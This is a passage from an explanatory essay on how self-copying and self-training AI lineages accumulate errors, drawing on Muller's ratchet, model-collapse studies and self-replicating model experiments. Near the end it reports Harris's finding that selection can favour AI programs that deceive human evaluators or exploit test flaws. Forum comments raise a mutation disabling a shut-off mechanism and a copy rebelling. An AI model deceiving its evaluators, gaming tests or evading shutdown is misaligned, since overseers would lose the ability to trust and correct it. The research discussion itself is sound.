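Part of the damage came from conflicting conventions. One lineage might have learned to answer a two-way question with "yes" or "no" and another with "1" or "2", and a single model cannot do both. But in a population that received the conflicting skills only in its last two generations, accuracy began to collapse before then, so the conflict did not determine when the collapse came. Something that increases with the generations must be involved, but the experiment could not separate the effect of the learned weights' age from that of the number of skills they held.

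These results weaken the parallel with sex. A child inherits a gene whole or not at all, whereas averaging parent models weakens a skill that only one of them has. Gilestro compares this to blending inheritance, the pre-Mendelian idea that offspring are an average of their parents. Fleeming Jenkin objected in 1867 that blending would halve a rare advantage at every cross. Sending each question to an intact specialist model is closer to genetic recombination, although it produces no single descendant.

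The experiment also tested whether merging specialists combines new skills from different lineages, the benefit Muller argued for in 1932. The ratchet stops through a different benefit, the repair of accumulated damage, which he argued for in 1964. Here there was little damage to repair. The lineages that never merged did not decay, because the old examples in their training data preserved their skills. Their accuracy on the first skill rose from 0.85 to 0.88.

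Recovery of lost content has only been simulated. An item that one lineage has lost may survive in another, but lineages that learned from similar data tend to lose the same things. If three lineages each have an even chance of still holding an item, Gilestro's formula gives a probability of 0.875 that at least one holds it when their losses are independent, but only 0.575 when the losses have a correlation of 0.8. Training a child on the average of its parents' outputs then gives a very rare item no better chance of being passed on than training on one parent picked at random, because the item is more likely to be present in the mixture but proportionally scarcer.

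Models can also exchange content by training on each other's published output. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, 2026) found that this can teach a model things missing from its own data, but also makes the models more alike. The exchange can therefore remove the differences between models that make it useful.

### Selection and verification

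A verifier, which is a person, program or model that accepts or rejects generated examples before training, can supply the selection that plain resampling lacks. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, tested this on computing the eigenvalues of matrices and summarising news, two tasks where training on generated data does damage. They found that even imperfect verifiers could prevent collapse.

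How much verification helps depends on what the verifier knows. Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved for linear regression that retraining on verified synthetic data can improve a model early on, but that the model eventually settles on the answer the verifier favors. If that answer is wrong, the gains level off and may reverse. They saw the same pattern in an image generator trained on handwritten digits.

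The extreme case is a population with no outside check. Gilestro simulated 60 agents, each with 12 variable traits, over 80 generations. When agents scored well only for agreeing with one another, the population settled on a confident consensus that was wrong. As Gilestro points out, this follows from the design, since a rule that rewards agreement produces agreement. The simulation makes the danger clear but gives little evidence of how often it occurs in real training systems.

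Verification can remove harmful errors in every generation, much as selection removes harmful mutations. But it only filters the examples it receives, so it cannot restore a rare correct answer that a model no longer produces. Even if the model still produces both rare and common correct answers, drift can eliminate the rare ones when the verifier accepts them all. Restoring them requires real data or another model that still has them.

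A 2026 report in *npj Artificial Intelligence* drew attention to a method that directly favours rare content. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes the method, which matches one in the preprint *ForTIFAI* by Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025). Language models tend to give high probability to text they generated themselves. The method, truncated cross-entropy, therefore ignores any word or word fragment in the training text that the model already predicts with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.9, so the model learns only from the less predictable ones.

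The method was tested on small Llama and Gemma models over six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data and a fixed amount of new human text was added, so the share of human text fell from 100% to about a sixth. Models trained with the method tolerated over 2.3 times more synthetic data before collapse began. The threshold has to be chosen carefully. In a test with a bell curve, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the loss of variety, but 0.80 could make the spread grow without limit.

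In biological terms, this is selection in favour of rare variants. It gives a dwindling item a tendency to recover, which resampling does not, but it favours rare mistakes as well as rare facts. Selection by confidence can also backfire. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites a proof that filtering generated data by the model's own confidence prevents collapse, but also a result by Qiao and colleagues (2026) that selection speeds up collapse when the selected data are biased.

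### What developers do

Vu and colleagues compared the published descriptions of successive Llama, GPT and Phi models and found that developers reuse old datasets and add newly collected material, so leading developers do not train in a closed loop. Microsoft's Phi models have used synthetic "textbook" data alongside human text since Phi 1.5. For Llama 4, released in 2025, Meta described a mix of publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products. Vu and colleagues think current practice most closely matches training on a sample of an accumulating pool, the setting in which Kazdan and colleagues saw slow decline rather than rapid collapse.

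Synthetic data play a larger part after initial training. Gilestro cites documented cases in which over 98 percent of the data for alignment, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour, were synthetic. Some generated text also enters training data unintentionally, since it makes up as much as 40 percent of the content on popular sites such as Quora, according to a study that Vu and colleagues cite.

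None of these works reports collapse in a deployed model, and Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models keep improving dramatically. This is good evidence against late collapse but weaker evidence against early collapse, because a model can lose many rare items while its average performance rises. To check for early collapse, someone would have to track the same rare facts and phrasings through successive releases. To explain any losses, they would also need to know what each model was trained on, which most developers' reports have left out since 2023.

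## Copying errors in self-copying AI

Developers can add real data to a training run or go back to an older model, but an AI that made its own successors might do neither. Whether its successors would decay like an asexual lineage depends on how it made them. It could copy its weight file exactly, copy the file with some weights altered, or train a new model on its own output. These methods differ greatly in U, the number of new harmful mutations per offspring in Haigh's formula. Exact copying reduces U almost to zero.

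### Exact copies

A weight file is a string of bits, which computers copy with very few errors. They can detect nearly all of those errors with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. If a copy's checksum differs from the original's, the computer can discard the copy and make another. Repairing a damaged copy requires redundancy, which is extra information the computer can use to reconstruct the damaged part.

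The simplest kind of redundancy is to keep three copies and take a majority vote on each bit. Suppose each copy of a bit is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two copies are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³ ≈ 3ε².

A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 16 billion bits. If the probability of miscopying a bit, ε, is one in a million, a single copy contains about 16,000 wrong bits. A majority vote on each bit among three copies reduces the average to 0.048 wrong bits per file, or one in about 20 files. A vote among five copies gets each bit wrong with a probability of about 10ε³, which leaves one wrong bit in about six million files.

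The vote has to take place in every generation. If three lines go 1,000 generations before anyone compares them, each has an error rate of about 1,000ε, and the vote gets about three bits in a million wrong. Voting every generation keeps the error rate to about three bits in a billion over the same period. The calculation also assumes independent errors, so the vote can't correct a bug that damages the same bit in all three copies. It also fails if the program that counts the votes is faulty.

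When U is close to zero, Haigh's formula puts almost the whole population in the best class, so there are practically no errors for the ratchet to accumulate. Even if every running copy disappeared, a stored file could restore the lineage.

### The debate over replicators that cannot mutate

In an online forum debate about why replicators keep mutating, one participant objected that engineers had solved the problem long ago. He or she said that, with a suitable code, a file stored at twice its original length can be recovered from any undamaged half, and that enough redundancy would probably prevent any errors before the end of the universe. Recovery from half the file is possible only when the locations of the damage are known. Otherwise, standard codes can repair damage to about a quarter of the file. The argument holds in both cases, because a little extra storage reduces errors enormously.

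The commenter who replied accepted this and found it alarming, because if a badly designed AI spread without ever mutating, its copies would never split into competing species and natural selection could not correct the mistake. That is true, but selection would not reliably correct it anyway, since it favours whatever reproduces best, whether or not humans would prefer it. Another commenter pointed out that an outpost of the AI at a distant star might choose to rebel. Copies with identical weights can still behave differently as their memories and circumstances diverge.

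Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had made a similar case about tiny self-copying machines in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. Selection changes a trait's average by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, so it can do very little if the copies hardly vary. Yudkowsky cited a proposal to encrypt the machines' instructions so that one wrong bit would scramble all the instructions. *To evolve or not to evolve* lists six measures against uncontrolled replication by machines in space, including error-correcting codes, which are also meant to keep the machines from evolving.

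A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied that evolution can matter without building anything complex, because a single mutation that disabled a shut-off mechanism might start unlimited growth. Errors therefore have to be unlikely across all the copies anyone will ever make, which is a stricter requirement than a low error rate per copy.

### Faults that bypass the instructions

Even with perfect instructions, a robot arm that misplaces a part may build another arm with the same fault. Yudkowsky mentioned this possibility but doubted that such faults would affect reproduction enough for selection to act on them. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) used such faults to explain why no alien self-copying space probes have been found in the solar system.

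Kowald models the process on the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins and is itself partly made of protein. Inaccurate ribosomes build even less accurate ones until the cell can no longer make working proteins, a collapse known as an error catastrophe. Above a critical accuracy, the error rate instead settles at a stable level, as it normally does in living cells. Kowald argues that probes would operate below this accuracy and break down "without a single bit being changed" in their computers.

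In Kowald's toy model, each generation of probes keeps 95 percent of the previous generation's function, and replication stops when function falls to 10 percent of the original. That takes 45 generations. If stars are five light years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home.

The toy model assumes the decline it illustrates, since any constant loss eventually reaches the limit. Kowald grants that designers could avoid this decline but argues that they would have no reason to, because greater precision slows replication and its benefits would come many thousands of years after the designers had died. This would have to be true of every civilisation, because the probes of a single exception could fill the galaxy. The model also gives all the probes in a generation the same quality, so selection has no better-built probes to favour. The argument has little bearing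 on an AI that runs on ordinary hardware, because a worn chip does not pass its wear on to the next one, but it would matter for an AI that also built its own factories.

### Copies with altered weights

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tests what happens when the weights themselves mutate. The tiny models had 10,761 weights each and ran in a sandbox. Their weights encoded both the ability to reproduce and a controller for a simple game, in which the player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. In each generation, Hintze drew 100 parents at random, favoring better players, and each parent produced one child. Models that could not reproduce had a fitness of zero.

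Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, about one weight changes per copy. The first two columns after the rate follow from the number of weights, and the rest are Hintze's results:

| Mutation rate per weight | Weights changed per copy | Exact copies | Populations that died out | Models able to reproduce at the end | Average game score |
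|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.08 | 34% | 75 | – | 57% |
| 3·10⁻⁵ | 0.32 | 72% | 12 | 26% | 59% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 | 90% | none reported | 61% | 60% |
| 3·10⁻⁶ | 0.03 | 97% | none reported | 75% | 57% |

At the three lower rates, about 90 percent of the models could reproduce at the start. The table omits the final figure for the highest rate because the few populations still running were the ones that had kept the ability to reproduce.

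Scores began at 50 percent and soon stalled. Hintze attributes this to mutations hitting both the controller and the machinery of reproduction. The machinery is the larger target, so most mutations that have any effect damage it. In a separate experiment, a single lineage that varied mainly in its controller reached a perfect score in 107 steps.

### Meltdown or error threshold?

Hintze calls the deaths a mutational meltdown, citing Lynch and colleagues, because damage built up faster than selection removed it. However, part of the feedback Lynch and colleagues described is missing, because the population could not shrink gradually. A working parent could have any number of children, so every generation had 100 new models until no working parent was left.

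Such a population goes extinct only if all 100 children fail in the same generation. If each child has a 10 percent chance of working, that happens about once in 38,000 generations, but at 2 percent it happens about once in eight. Extinction would therefore have come suddenly, after a long decline in the share of working models. The decline still reinforced itself somewhat, because drift is stronger when fewer models can be parents.

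An error threshold may have contributed at the highest error rate. With only 34 percent of copies exact, Eigen's condition σQ > 1 requires the best genome to reproduce 2.9 times as fast as its competitors. Each success in the game's 80 trials multiplied fitness by 1.2, so the best genome would need six more successes than its competitors. This calculation overstates the required lead, since many weight changes don't affect what a model does. At the lowest error rate, the best genome needs an advantage of only about 3 percent, and one extra success gives it 20 percent.

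The share of working models fell even at that lowest rate, where drift is the more natural explanation. In a population of 100, selection has little effect on a mutation that lowers fitness by less than about 1 percent, so many small losses of reliability can spread to the whole population by chance, as in Muller's ratchet. The deaths look more like the end of a ratchet than like Lynch's full meltdown, but the experiment cannot show whether drift or an error threshold caused them, because every population was the same size. At the same mutation rates, larger populations would last much longer if the cause was drift, but hardly any longer if it was an error threshold.

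### Selection for fewer errors

Twelve populations at the highest rate escaped extinction by ceasing to mutate. For 20 consecutive generations, every child had exactly the same weights as its parent. A line that copies itself exactly loses no children to lethal mutations, so it spreads through the population, but it also stops adapting. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which exact copies had a fitness of zero, and all 80 died out.

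The forum debate began with the opposite prediction, that any mutation rate above zero would tend to rise towards a stable optimum. The twelve populations are evidence against this as a general rule. Selection usually lowers the mutation rate in organisms too, but drift and the resources needed for accurate copying keep it from reaching zero, which it can do in software.

Selection also improved copying in another of Hintze's experiments, in which models inherited a text and each new model learned it from scratch. Hintze deliberately started with a founder that copied poorly, and only about 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies. With 24 offspring, it would produce an average of 1.3 exact copies, barely enough to replace itself. In each of the next three generations, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked. Two mutations then spread through the population, and by generation 16 copy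 fidelity had reached 92 percent.

The result depended on the selection criterion. In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how few resources their development had used, regardless of whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 parental places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, so the population died out in generation 18. This extinction required neither drift nor a gradual build-up of mutations.

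A lineage can also become better at tolerating errors. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with about half a million random programs of 32 bytes each. The first self-copying programs to spread needed all 32 bytes for copying. More compact ones later replaced them and were more likely to keep working after random changes. This happened even when the programs had no other task, though tasks sped it up.

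### Content that selection ignores

A lineage that reproduces accurately can still lose some of the information it carries. Hintze followed a line of models that inherited a text containing 100 facts, where selection acted only on the accuracy and cost of copying. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. At that rate, half the facts would have changed after about 700 steps. Another line carried a short story, which lost its title and about 40 percent of its length.

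A garbled fact did not make a model worse at reproducing, so these changes were selectively neutral, unlike the harmful mutations in Muller's ratchet. They would still be harmful to a person who relied on the facts.

### Teaching a successor

Large models contain far more knowledge than would fit in one inherited text, so a successor would have to learn from samples of its parent's output. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a language model with 0.6 billion weights. A new model, starting from random weights, trained on up to 2 billion tokens of the parent's text. It learned to match both the tokens and the probabilities the parent gave to every possible next token.

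On seven standard tests, the child recovered 36 percent of its parent's margin over chance. For example, if guessing scored 25 and the parent scored 65, such a child would score about 39. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with 79 for the parent. It kept half of the facts the parent was most confident about and a quarter of the others, which resembles the loss of rare content in model collapse.

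Much of the gap may reflect too little training. The parent had learned from about 36 trillion tokens, 18,000 times as many as the child. Hintze's best-fitting curve for the seven tests levels off at 41 percent however much training the child gets, which would mean a large permanent loss, but a straight line fits the data equally well. The curve for factual questions implies very little permanent loss, since it rises to 76 correct answers at 100 billion tokens, almost the parent's score.

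Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, but measured only one generation. If every child kept 36 percent of its parent's margin, about 5 percent of the original margin would remain after three generations. Nothing yet shows that the losses would multiply this way, and they might not, because a weaker parent may be easier to match.

### Descendants by design

An AI that can design its successors would not have to rely on random changes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this as a branching tree in which each program designs the next and no line returns to an earlier design. Humans set each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants get.

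The basic model does not guarantee that fitness rises. If every program designs a slightly worse successor, fitness can fall to zero. This decline is as irreversible as in Muller's ratchet, but it comes from bad design and does not require drift.

Harris proves that two further conditions prevent this. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must devote at least a fixed share η of its offspring to "locked" copies, which produce only exact copies of themselves. Average fitness then approaches the highest value any line can reach.

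Suppose that value is 2 and η is 10 percent. At most 90 percent of an unlocked program's offspring are also unlocked, so the unlocked population can grow at most 1.8-fold per generation. Locked copies with a fitness of 1.9 grow 1.9-fold. After 100 generations, the locked population has grown by a factor about 220 times as large as the unlocked population's, so locked copies come to dominate. Better designs that appear later produce their own locked copies, which overtake the earlier ones in the same way.

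The proof tracks proportions in an effectively infinite population, so chance can never eliminate the best design. A small real population could lose that design by chance unless someone had saved a copy. Harris also leaves out communication between AIs, merging, and the reuse of parts from earlier systems, any of which might restore something a lineage had lost.

In this model, high fitness means only that a program succeeds in obtaining computing power. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness independently of real capability, the same process maximises both deception and capability. Judging programs by automated tests instead would remove the reward for deceiving people, although programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests.
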